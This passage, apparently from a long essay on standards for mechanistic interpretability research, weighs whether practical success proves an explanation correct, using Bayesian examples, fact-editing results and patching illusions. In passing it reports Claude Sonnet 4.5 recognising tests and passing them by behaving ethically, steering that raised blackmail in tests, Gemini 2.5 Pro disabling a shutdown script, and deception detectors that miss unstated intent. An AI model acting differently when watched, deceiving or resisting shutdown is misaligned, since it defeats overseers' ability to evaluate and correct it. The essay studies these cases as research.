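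European law offers a way to give a guideline force. Companies that follow an officially recognised technical standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. If European standards bodies wrote rules for testing explanations of a model's internals, companies would have a strong reason to follow them. The standards bodies would need a settled text to work from, with items that different assessors apply consistently, and Lan and colleagues' lists aren't close to that yet.

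Strict rules for circuit explanations might also lead a company to leave them out, if it could satisfy Article 13 with ordinary performance tests. A regulator could avoid this by applying the rules only when a company relies on such an explanation in place of another test, for example to justify less human supervision of the triage system.

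## If a method works in practice, is its explanation correct?

A company that has to defend an explanation of its model might argue that the explanation must be right because the method works. Lan and colleagues expect researchers to raise the same objection, asking why they should check anything else if they can steer a model well.

Practical success is some evidence that an explanation is correct. Changing activations at random will rarely switch a model's answer from "Mary" to "John" and leave the rest of its behaviour alone, so an intervention that does this reliably has probably changed something that matters to the model's output. Usefulness is also a harder test to pass than plausibility, because a theme that people have only imagined in the texts that activate a direction is unlikely to help them control the model.

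Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how Neel Nanda's interpretability team came to value practical tests after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. At first the team measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations. Accuracy improved, but they couldn't tell what the improvement would make possible. They learned more from trying the autoencoders on practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false.

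In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says autoencoders are good at suggesting hypotheses when researchers don't know what is happening inside a model, but simpler tools do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. The team doubts it could have reached this conclusion with any confidence without practical tasks.

### What pragmatic interpretability claims

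The team calls its new approach pragmatic interpretability. Researchers choose a goal that matters for the safety of future AI systems, then look for a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models that tracks that goal. They try the simplest methods first and develop complicated ones only if the simple ones fail.

Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 language model. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on two prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user. They used the difference as a steering vector, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

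Making the vector took only a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoder features did no better, despite years of work on them. Google DeepMind concludes that a highly incomplete understanding of the model was enough to do something useful.

This is different from claiming that success proves an explanation correct. The post describes the Sonnet work as using the model's internals for control, not understanding. The work wouldn't count as mechanistic interpretability under the definition Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which requires a causal-mechanistic explanation that evidence could falsify.

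*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that practical tests help researchers find out what is true. In a simple version of a proxy task, a researcher uses a hypothesis to predict the effect of an intervention. If the prediction comes true, the post counts this as evidence that the researcher's understanding is real. This is reasonable, but the strength of the evidence depends on whether other hypotheses lead to the same prediction.

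The team also says that a paper offering a method should compare it with simple baselines, while one offering understanding should test non-trivial predictions. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical reply, objects that these two kinds of contribution don't stay separate in practice. If interpretability methods have to beat simpler ones to stay in use, researchers will keep whatever performs best, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model. This is a good reason not to judge every paper by comparison with baselines, but it doesn't show that researchers should give up outcome tests.

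The team says researchers should judge even ambitious reverse engineering by how much it helps with tasks, not by reconstruction error. This is the closest it comes to the objection that Lan and colleagues describe. But its "tasks" include predictions that test an explanation, so it disagrees less with people who want guidelines than it first appears to.

### How much a success should change your mind

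Restarting a computer often fixes it, whatever was wrong, so a successful restart gives little support to any particular theory of the fault. We can quantify the same problem in interpretability.

Suppose you think there is a 0.3 chance that an explanation is right. If it is right, an intervention based on it will work with probability 0.9. If it is wrong, the intervention will still work with probability 0.6, perhaps because the researcher has found a different mechanism that has the same effect. (All of these figures are invented.) After a success, the probability that the explanation is right becomes

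(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27/0.69 ≈ 0.39

Success has raised your confidence, but you should still think the explanation is more likely to be wrong than right.

Splitting the 0.7 chance of being wrong into two equally likely cases shows why the change is so small. In the first, a rival mechanism makes the intervention work just as well, 90% of the time. In the second, the researcher has found nothing in particular, and the intervention works only 30% of the time. The average is still 60%, so the split doesn't change the original assumptions.

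| Possibility | Probability before | Chance that the intervention works | Probability after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation is right | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.39 |
| A rival explanation is right | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.46 |
| The researcher found nothing in particular | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

The success is good evidence against luck, lowering its probability from 0.35 to 0.15. But luck isn't the only alternative to the explanation. The success doesn't favor the explanation over its rival, because both made the same prediction.

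Now suppose the researcher finds a test that the explanation passes with probability 0.8 if it is right and only 0.1 if it is wrong. A pass raises the original 0.3 much further:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24/0.31 ≈ 0.77

Even a correct explanation is less likely to pass this test, but passing is better evidence because a wrong explanation will usually fail. About five independent successes on the practical test would provide as much evidence, but repeated successes are rarely independent. If a rival mechanism made the intervention work on one set of prompts, it will probably do so on the next set too.

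Failures are more informative. The probability would drop from 0.3 to about 0.10 if the intervention in the first example failed, or to about 0.09 if the second test failed. So practical tests can be very good at exposing bad ideas, as Nanda's team found with autoencoders, even when passing them does little to confirm good ones.

The most important number is the chance that the method would work even if its explanation were wrong. Researchers seldom know it, but they can sometimes estimate it by trying the same intervention where it shouldn't work if the explanation is correct.

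### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) examined a similar question. Earlier researchers had used a technique called causal tracing to find where a language model stores facts, and had then edited the layers it identified. The edits worked, which seemed to support the claim about where the facts were stored. Many other studies had checked claims about a component's role in the same way, by changing the component and observing the model's behaviour.

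Causal tracing is a kind of activation patching. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original output of a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability comes back. If restoring layers 4 to 8 brings most of it back, those layers seem to carry the fact.

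Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J had learned. Many seemed to be stored well outside the layers that researchers normally edit. They then used ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one MLP layer, to replace each fact with a false claim, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They repeated this at nine layers and scored each edit from 0 (no improvement in the false answer's probability) to 1 (the largest improvement possible).

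If editing works because it changes the place where the fact is stored, it should work best where tracing finds the fact, but it didn't. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

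One reason for caution is that the editing scores left little variation for tracing to predict. They averaged 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried four other editing tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, with three more editing methods. In these tests, success varied more for reasons other than the choice of layer, which now explained an average of 58.5% of the variation. Tracing still explained at most another 3.2 percentage points.

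Tracing contributed most clearly in a task designed to resemble it, where the researchers trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name. Even there, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

As a rough illustration, we can treat the two average scores as probabilities, so that an edit works with probability 0.99 if the fact is stored at that layer and 0.96 if it is stored elsewhere. A successful edit would then raise a belief that the fact is stored at that layer from 0.30 to about 0.31. The method is excellent for changing the fact, but its success is almost no evidence of where the model stored it.

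Hase and colleagues think causal tracing and editing address different questions, and they don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the model, while editing shows where a change can override it. To explain the difference, they suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some happen to. They tested short English prompts on two models that are small by present standards, so the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere. Their result is still a clear case of an intervention succeeding for reasons that didn't depend on the explanation behind it.

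### Patching through a dormant pathway

One way this can happen is that an intervention switches on a route through the network that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how with a network so small that we can follow it by hand. (Nanda therefore helped to document one of the main weaknesses of practical success two years before he argued for pragmatic interpretability.)

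The network takes a number x and returns the same number. In between, it has three hidden values:

- The first is a copy of x, but nothing reads it.
- The second is always 0, but the network would double it and add it to the output if it were anything else.
- The third is a copy of x, and the network adds it to the output.

If x is 3, the hidden values are (3, 0, 3) and the output is 2 × 0 + 3 = 3. The output comes entirely from the third value. Replacing it with its value from a run where x is 5 gives (3, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected.

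But a researcher could also patch a direction that combines the first two values equally. Their total is 3 in the first run and 5 in the second, so the patch adds 1 to each of them, giving (4, 1, 3). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. This patch works perfectly too, even though the first value has no effect on the output and the second is always 0 in normal use. The size of the patch came from the difference in the first value between the two runs, but the patch changed the output only through the second value.

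Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. In the Mary and John task, some attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on information about which name came first, and the Name Movers in later layers use it. The MLP in layer 8 sits between them, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it.

The team used distributed alignment search to look for a direction in that MLP layer that carried the names' positions. This method trains a direction so that patching it has the desired effect on the model's answer. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names and measured what percentage of the original logit difference disappeared, where 100% would mean the model no longer preferred the right name on average. For comparison, they did the same in the residual stream, the running total of earlier layers' outputs that later layers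 read.

| What they patched | Fall in the logit difference | Answers that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its causally irrelevant part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

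The first two rows seem to conflict. Replacing everything in the layer slightly helped the model, while replacing one direction within it removed almost half of the model's preference. The third row shows why. At least three quarters of the dimensions in the MLP layer's activations have no effect on its output, and the trained direction lay partly among them. Removing that part from the direction cut the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%, so most of the apparent success depended on activity that has no effect by itself.

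The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect. The check can therefore distinguish a doubtful success from a better one with only one more patch. A researcher who reported only the 46.7% would probably have given the wrong explanation for an intervention that worked.

The same mechanism may explain the puzzle about facts. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to a ROME-style edit. An edit could therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

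### Was it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call cases like this an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. (This team, which includes developers of distributed alignment search, is not the one that reconciled the two algebra papers.) They argue that the definition can count even intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions, so a test based on it can reject good explanations. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

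The toy network shows why the definition is open to dispute. Makelov and colleagues admit that the line between real and illusory directions is artificial in this network, because its three hidden values are just one way of describing the activations. Rotating the axes can put the combined direction in the third value's role. But they argue that any such rotation in GPT-2 small would mix the activations of separate components.

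Alternatively, the MLP layer may contain two representations of the names' positions that normally cancel out. Patching one would then stop them from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they think it is unlikely because their results suggest that almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would need to contain such a pair.

The dispute is partly over what to call these directions. Both teams could accept the 46.7% figure and still disagree about whether the direction is part of the model's normal computation. Wu and colleagues credit the original examples with moving the field forward. If they are right about the cause, better training and evaluation might prevent many of these cases, but researchers still couldn't tell from a patch's success which cases remained.

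It also matters how a researcher found the intervention. Distributed alignment search looks for directions that change the answer, so finding one that does is weak evidence of anything else. Google DeepMind describes a better case, in which researchers studying why models make things up came across autoencoder features that were active for people or things the model had learned facts about. Steering with those features could make the model invent an answer instead of saying it didn't know, or say it didn't know the answers to easy questions.

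The team acknowledges that there are many ways to cheat at finding a vector with this effect. It considers this one more interesting because the search that found the features did not use information about whether the model refused to answer. A match between two things that the researchers measured separately is harder to dismiss.

### What steering results leave open

The Sonnet 4.5 result also has a rival explanation. The model might never have misbehaved in a real situation, and the steering vector might have happened to contain concepts related to misbehaviour. In that case, subtracting the vector would have caused the problem it seemed to reveal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raises this possibility and says that it probably didn't happen, but that researchers should check for it. The paper also asks whether the model might be detecting fictional scenarios in general, including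 tests.

The result is harder to interpret because several steering vectors completely stopped the model from saying that it was being tested, but didn't make it more likely to commit blackmail in Anthropic's tests. Those vectors may have suppressed the remarks without reducing the model's awareness of the test. Or the vectors that did increase blackmail may have done something besides reducing that awareness.

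Applying the same vector where the model shows no sign of suspecting a test could separate these explanations. If the vector increases misbehaviour only by reducing this suspicion, it should have little effect there. If it encourages misbehaviour directly, the rate should still rise. Applying a random vector of the same size would show how much of the change came from disturbing the model at all.

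Tests designed to measure understanding can have the same weakness. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged other researchers to discover it. Finding the goal didn't prove that the investigators understood the model, because they had a dataset in which a small share of the documents were obviously suspicious, and some solutions amounted to a sophisticated search of the text. Google DeepMind still values the experiment, but thinks it's highly unclear whether those solutions would work on a real hidden goal.

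The problem also affects methods that don't use a model's internals. Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning and concluded that the model was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

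This is a good practical result, and the written reasoning supports the explanation. But a model with a weak preference for staying on might also obey a firmer order. A sharper test would create the same conflict between instructions without the threat of shutdown. If the model is merely confused, it should remove other obstacles to finishing the task about as often as it resists shutdown.

Lan and colleagues, citing Tan and colleagues, warn that steering may also degrade when inputs differ from those the researchers used, and they recommend testing it on varied benchmarks. A steering method that fails on new prompts is less useful, whether or not its explanation is correct. The failure would also count against an explanation that predicted success on those prompts, though a correct explanation might apply only to the original ones.

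### Does defining "steering well" answer the objection?

Lan and colleagues reply to the argument from practical success that somebody still has to define "steering well", or people will judge it subjectively. They want the definition to rest on recorded results. They also want researchers to check after deployment whether the benchmark resembled real use, and to retest the method on better benchmarks if the first one missed important cases.

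This is good advice about measuring success. In a made-up example, steering raises a model's refusal rate from 50% to 80% on harmful requests, but also from 2% to 30% on harmless ones. One developer might conclude from these results that the method works, and another might conclude from the same results that it ruins the model. Success is similarly unclear for the Sonnet vectors, because a vector can stop remarks about tests without changing what the model does.

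Lan and colleagues show that success needs careful measurement, but this doesn't answer the objection. Someone who thinks practical success is enough can agree with them, define success precisely, measure it on a representative set of inputs, confirm it after deployment, and still say that nothing more is necessary. To answer the objection, Lan and colleagues would also have to show that even carefully measured success doesn't prove the explanation correct, which they haven't done.

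ROME's edits succeeded on hundreds of facts by a clearly defined measure, but their success didn't show where the facts were stored. Better benchmarks would have measured the edits' success more reliably without solving this problem. Researchers had to compare the result with what a rival explanation predicted.

### What each claim requires

The right test depends on what the researcher is claiming. The same steering vector for Sonnet 4.5 could support at least five claims, and they need different evidence:

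| Claim | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| Subtracting the vector raises the measured rate of misbehaviour | The rate with and without the vector, on enough prompts |
| The vector is a better tool than the alternatives | The same measurements for prompting, fine-tuning and other vectors |
| The method works on other inputs or models | Results on those inputs or models |
| The vector represents the model's awareness of being tested | Tests that separate this from related concepts, such as fiction |
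| The model misbehaves more because it no longer thinks it is being tested | Tests that separate this from the vector causing misbehaviour directly |

The first three claims are about usefulness, so outcome tests are enough to support them. A guideline should not demand a circuit from someone who claims only that a vector changes a model's behaviour. The last two claims are about what happens inside the model. To support these, researchers have to test a case where rival explanations predict different results. Sometimes several explanations will pass every available test, but researchers can still claim that the method is useful.

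Many papers claim both that a method works and that its explanation is correct in a single sentence, such as "we found the model's awareness of tests and removed it". A guideline could recommend that researchers state the two claims separately, so that readers don't treat a strong practical result as more evidence for the explanation than it is.

The distinction is harder to maintain when nobody can measure the outcome that matters. Google DeepMind uses proxy tasks because researchers can rarely study future models directly. Its example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". The detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss a model that deceives people without stating its intent.

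A developer who wants to use the detector on a more capable model has no outcome data for that model yet. One reason to expect it to keep working would be that it responds to deception itself rather than to certain words. But this is a claim about mechanism, and a high score on the old benchmark doesn't support it, because a detector that responded only to those words would have scored just as well.

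## Would standards stifle new methods or come too early?

Even a test that suits a claim can take more work than it is worth, or discourage researchers from pursuing an idea that doesn't fit the rules yet. Lan and colleagues respond to four related objections: that standards restrict research, that they come too early, that methods change too fast, and that good practice is too hard to define. They also warn that a study can pass a checklist and look more rigorous than it is. They generally answer these concerns by arguing that guidelines should be few and well justified, and that researchers should remove any that turn out to be arbitrary.

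### Rules that suit only some researchers

Barez and colleagues distinguish six orientations in interpretability research. Pragmatic researchers want safety interventions that work on proxy tasks, ambitious researchers want a complete account of the mechanism, and developmental researchers study how models learn. Researchers in the other three groups look for the causes of a model's behaviour over time, get models to interpret themselves, or automate the search for mechanisms.

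A rule that every circuit must be minimal makes sense for the ambitious group, but it doesn't apply to research that asks a model to describe its own activations. A rule that every method must help with a practical task would suit the pragmatic group, but it would have excluded the papers on algebra networks, which had no practical use.

Some researchers do want a rule like the second one. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) objects that a paper can be accepted for a novel method without demonstrating any application, and argues that applications hold methods to a higher standard. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* also favours methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement, but it admits that this preference could narrow the field's mission and calls it a "research bet". Researchers can reasonably choose their own projects on such a bet, but it's a poor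 reason to impose a rule on people who have bet on something else.

*SMRS* (2025), which proposes a reporting standard for surrogate models (fast approximations of slow simulations), answers a similar objection. It says critics confuse standardisation with prescription, because researchers could use any kind of model as long as they evaluated it consistently. This argument works well for surrogates because everybody agrees that a surrogate should match its simulation, but interpretability researchers disagree about how to evaluate explanations. If a conference required everyone to report a faithfulness score, researchers could still choose their methods, but the conference would be taking a side on what an explanation is for.

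The objection is therefore right about most field-wide rules, but it is much weaker against a rule that applies only to people who make a particular claim, such as that a circuit is minimal.

### The case for leaving a young field alone

The best argument for waiting comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about the features and circuits of the image-recognition network InceptionV1. It draws on philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn's idea of normal science, in which researchers share a paradigm that includes a rough agreement on what to study and how. In 2020 interpretability researchers had no such agreement. Some wanted benchmarks, as in machine learning, and others wanted studies with users. *Zoom In* suggested that researchers could instead study a network as biologists study an organism, and make claims about it that evidence could falsify.

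Olah and colleagues point out that early microscopes had little scientific impact for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he had seen, including the first picture of a cell. His discovery was qualitative, and a rule that every observation needs a statistical test would not have helped him. They also see value in bold claims that may be false. Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells in 1839, and biologists still accept two of them, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues labelled their own three main claims about neural networks "speculative".

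Their evidence for individual features was anything but casual. They offered seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves:

1. Images that they generated to activate the neurons contained curves.
2. The photographs that activated the neurons most strongly contained curves at the expected angle.
3. The neurons responded as expected to artificial curves.
4. When the researchers rotated an image, one neuron stopped firing and the neuron for the next angle took over.
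5. The researchers could read a method for detecting curves from the weights.
6. Later neurons used the output to detect things that involve curves, such as circles.
7. When the researchers set all the weights by hand to follow that method, the result behaved much like the original neurons.

The team also explains how someone could prove its explanation wrong. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change if they edit its weights, so a failed prediction would count against the explanation. This test is harder than several on Lan and colleagues' lists, and the team adopted it without any guideline.

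### What a striking picture can prove

Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, warn that summary statistics can mislead a young field. Their standard example is Anscombe's quartet, four datasets with the same mean, standard deviation and correlation that look very different when plotted. In their own work, a change to how they trained sparse autoencoders looked promising on summary statistics, and they discovered a problem only when they inspected the features.

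They describe careful measurement of a metric that nobody has validated as a kind of "cargo-cult science", which copies the outward signs of rigour. They argue that numbers are most useful for choosing between a few known hypotheses, and that interpretability researchers often don't know which hypotheses to consider. A nineteenth-century physicist who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy, for example, would have missed nuclear physics.

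Olah and Jermyn judge a qualitative result by looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern too complex to be noise or a fault in the measuring method. They think such a result holds up even if the researcher picked the best example. For instance, Hooke's cells would be just as real if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first.

This is right for a claim that something exists, but not for a claim about how common it is. Suppose a researcher inspects 500 neurons and publishes the five clearest. The interpretations of those five may be correct even if the other 495 neurons have no clear interpretation. Olah and colleagues make a claim about how common understandable neurons are when they say that the typical neuron, or combination of neurons, is understandable. They base this on thousands of hours of study but give no success rate from a random sample. They also describe one neuron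 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They admit that their evidence for the same features forming in different models is anecdotal.

Structure in a result can also come from the wrong source. Olah and Jermyn note that some saliency maps look detailed mainly because they reproduce the outlines of the original image, and they accept that it is very easy to fool yourself with qualitative work. In a well-known warning from neuroscience, two researchers applied the field's standard tools, including ablation, to the 6502, an old microprocessor whose design engineers understand completely. The tools produced plausible results that did not explain how the chip works.

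Lan and colleagues consider visual appeal insufficient evidence for any claim without a randomisation check. This is closer to the defence of qualitative research than it sounds, because Olah and Jermyn also want a further argument or experiment when structure might have come from another source. Randomising the weights is one way to find out whether the structure came from training. A guideline could require that check where it applies and accept a different one elsewhere.

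The field's youth is also a reason for caution. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* observes that new methods in mainstream machine learning have to show gains on established benchmarks, while interpretability has no equally clear signal of success. Machine-learning researchers can work quickly and loosely because a bad idea will usually score badly, but interpretability researchers who work this way may never find out that an idea was bad.

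### When would it stop being too early?

Lan and colleagues agree that freedom helped the field at the start. They say that they want to begin a process, not impose a finished framework, and that drafts would show where researchers disagree. They fear that if the field waits, its literature will become too large and varied to organise.

Advocates of the guidelines are in a little awkward a position, because they say both that nobody is sure what counts as good practice and that researchers have learned enough to start setting standards. Both claims can be true if they apply to different practices. Researchers have documented the pitfalls of activation patching for years, but they have much less experience checking models' descriptions of their own internals.

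People who think it is too early for standards rarely say what would have to change first. Their objection would be more useful if they named a condition, such as a method that reliably recovers known mechanisms in realistic networks. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) already called for formal definitions and evidence-based evaluation, and described the need as urgent because European regulation was coming. Nine years later, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* still reports that the field lacks agreed standards. It does seem too early to require a minimum faithfulness score, but not to ask researchers to publish their failed cases.

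### Will the methods last long enough?

Lan and colleagues expect patching, steering and circuit discovery to last. They compare guidelines for these methods to good programming habits, which have outlasted many programming tools.

They are probably right about patching, which they still use as the basis of their own example audit and which Zhang and Nanda were already testing in 2023. Sparse autoencoders have a less settled history. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers could use them on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's team had lost much of its enthusiasm for them, and Barez and colleagues now also survey newer related methods called transcoders and crosscoders. Agreeing on a detailed rule for autoencoders could easily have taken longer than the rule would have stayed useful.

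The comparison with random weights remained useful for much longer. Adebayo and colleagues used it in 2018 to test saliency maps, and Heap and colleagues used it in 2025 to test descriptions of autoencoder features. The two techniques were completely different, but researchers drew the same conclusion from both, that the output showed what the network had learned. A rule about that conclusion can outlive any one technique, though its wording may have to change.

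A bad rule also does more harm when techniques change quickly. If a conference revises its rules once a year and a technique is popular for two years, a mistake could affect half of that time. Rules about particular techniques should therefore be the easiest to change.

### Is good practice too hard to define?

Mahale's results give this objection some support. The type of ablation and the source of corrupted prompts, acting together, accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), while the metric accounted for only 0.7%. Yet the metric affected the written statements more than any other choice did. A committee that wanted circuits of consistent size might therefore standardise the ablation and leave most of the contradictory statements in place. On another model or task, the metric might not be the right choice to standardise either.

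Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines needn't define everything. If the right threshold for successful steering varies from case to case, the guideline shouldn't set one. It should only require researchers to test steering on a benchmark that represents the intended use. Researchers who can't follow a practice, perhaps for technical reasons, would estimate how much uncertainty this adds to their claim.

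This shifts some of the difficulty to defining "represents". It's also hard to quantify the uncertainty left by a test you couldn't run. If a researcher can't ablate anything in a company's private model, nobody could confidently say that the missing test makes the claim 20% less certain. The researcher could more usefully drop the causal claim and say that the evidence shows only a correlation.

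Some tests can be defined precisely. Shi and colleagues released software for their statistical tests of circuits, so other researchers don't have to write their own. But a test can be precise and still be a bad requirement, as their equivalence test showed. The objection is a strong reason to avoid most numerical thresholds, but only a weak one against asking researchers what they did.

### When passing becomes the goal

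Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming for it. *BenCSSmark* (2026), which proposes benchmarks for the use of language models in the social sciences, warns that its own project could have this effect. Benchmarks can lead people to treat only what they can measure as relevant, and can encourage technical improvements at the expense of new ideas. One remedy the paper proposes is to keep adding new datasets.

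Researchers could optimize for some of the scores in the proposed guidelines. Mahale cites a finding by Hsia and colleagues that sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores can rise without any change in the model's predictions or the explanation.

It doesn't take dishonesty. Suppose a worthless circuit has a 10% chance of passing a test under any one combination of settings. If a researcher tries ten combinations and the results are independent, the chance of at least one pass is

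1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

A researcher who then reports only the pass may sincerely believe that the other nine settings were wrong.

Lan and colleagues want guidelines to be "Guides, not Doctrines" and only one part of judging a study, but they also want hospitals and other outsiders to be able to certify findings. A hospital manager who sees that a study has passed an audit is unlikely to read the discussion behind it, and fewer people will check the findings as trust in the certificate grows.

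Rerunning experiments makes cheating harder. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes MechEvalAgent, an AI system that evaluates a study's code as well as its text. It checks whether the claims fit the evidence, whether the results can be reproduced and whether they generalise. The team tested it on 30 research outputs from people and AI agents. Such a system should catch an invented experiment that a tool reading only the text would accept. However, researchers who know its checklist can prepare for it. An auditor could make this harder by choosing one extra test after the study is finished.

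This is the most serious of the five objections in the long run. The field will get older and its definitions may improve, but researchers will be more tempted to aim for a pass as more people rely on the result.

### Sixty runs for one result

Suppose a guideline requires five random seeds, three types of ablation and four sets of prompts, in every combination. That makes 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 runs for a single result. The cost depends heavily on what "seed" means:

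| What the seed changes | What the researcher has to run |
|---|---|
| Which prompts the analysis samples | 60 analyses |
| The starting weights of a sparse autoencoder | 5 autoencoder training runs and 60 analyses |
| The starting weights of the model | 5 model training runs and 60 analyses |

If one analysis of a small model takes ten minutes on one GPU (the kind of chip that runs most AI models), 60 analyses take ten hours and can run overnight. If one analysis of a large model takes eight GPUs for six hours, 60 take 2,880 GPU-hours. At a hypothetical price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, those 60 would cost $7,200, and the analyses for a paper with ten such results would cost $72,000.

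A large AI company could easily pay this, but most doctoral students and independent researchers couldn't, and neither could a reviewer who wanted to repeat the work. Only a few companies could meet the requirement in the last row of the table for a large model. Lan and colleagues say interpretability is unusually accessible because it takes fewer resources than other fields. An expensive rule would take away that advantage. Outside researchers might then study only small models and leave claims about large ones to the companies that sell them.

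The 60 runs might not vary the right things, since the grid leaves out the metric, which takes relatively little compute to vary. Mahale covered 15,840 combinations with only 1,320 circuit searches, because each search could be reused with four metrics and three size thresholds.

Researchers could save money by running a random sample of a fifth of the 60 combinations of settings. If 12 of the 60 would contradict the main result, 12 runs chosen at random would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. Changing one setting at a time would take ten runs (one starting point, four more seeds, two more ablations and three more prompt sets), but it would miss disagreements that appear only when two settings change together, so the random sample is a better compromise. The sample is less likely to catch rarer problems, so researchers should report how many combinations they tried.

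### Can guidelines stay minimal?

Lan and colleagues' own examples suggest that this will be difficult. They would "enforce replicability checks" by requiring researchers to rerun published experiments with small changes, such as different starting weights. If that means the model's own weights, this is the check in the last row of the table. They would also require that a method recover known mechanisms before anyone applies it to other models, and that confirmed claims pass three tests on unfamiliar data. They present these only as examples, and each would catch real mistakes, but together they are more than a minimal standard.

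A venue that enforced the list would probably make it longer. Every embarrassing error gives someone a reason to add an item, but few people have a reason to spend time removing one. Authors will usually find it easier to comply with a pointless rule than to argue against it. The venue will have no record of researchers who gave up on a project because of the rule. A busy reviewer may also treat a recommendation as a requirement, because a missing item is easier to spot than a weak argument.

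Good intentions are therefore unlikely to keep the list short, but a limit on the total burden might. A conference could allow eight items and add a ninth only by removing another. It could also cap the extra computation it expects, for example at the amount the original experiments used. Researchers would then have to argue about which checks are most valuable, which is more useful than arguing about whether each has some value. Lan and colleagues list enforcing standards without stifling innovation as a problem they haven't solved.

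### Ways to protect exploration

Four designs could leave room for new work:

| Design | How it protects exploration | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate labels for exploratory and confirmatory claims | Researchers can publish a hypothesis without testing it fully | Readers ignore the label, or reviewers treat "exploratory" as second-rate |
| Comply or explain | Researchers can skip a test that doesn't suit their work | Explanations turn into stock phrases |
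| Expiry dates | A rule ends unless someone argues for keeping it | Committees renew everything automatically |
| Requirements that grow with the claim | A modest claim needs only modest evidence | Researchers hint at a strong claim but formally make a weak one |

Labeling claims as exploratory or confirmatory would address a real confusion. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) argues that most empirical research on statistical methods is exploratory, but that researchers present it as confirmatory or readers mistake it for confirmatory work. It recommends study protocols and a clear statement of which kind of research a paper contains. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that psychology responded to the same kind of problem partly by registering plans in advance. Labels should apply to individual claims rather than whole papers,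 since one paper can report both a feature found by exploration and a proper test of it on new data.

Requiring more evidence for stronger claims is the most useful of the four, because it addresses several objections at once. The 2026 survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* uses a version of this approach. To describe what a feature means, researchers need to test it on new examples and show that it differs from similar features. To claim that it predicts or controls something, they need fair comparisons with other methods. A claim about mechanism also needs evidence about what the model computes without intervention. The survey judges each claim in its own setting and doesn't give the paper an overall score.

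Under such a scheme, Olah and colleagues could have published their curve detectors with the evidence they had. They could also have published their suggestion that the same features form in many models, with the "speculative" label they gave it. They would have needed a random sample of neurons only for the claim about what is typical. The scheme also requires nothing extra from a student with one GPU, provided the student claims no more than a small experiment can support.

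The other designs would help in limited cases. A comply-or-explain policy suits unusual methods that the rule writers didn't foresee, and an expiry date of perhaps two years suits rules about a single technique. An editor would still have to read the explanations and compare each paper's abstract with its registered claim.

### How would anyone know that standards were doing harm?

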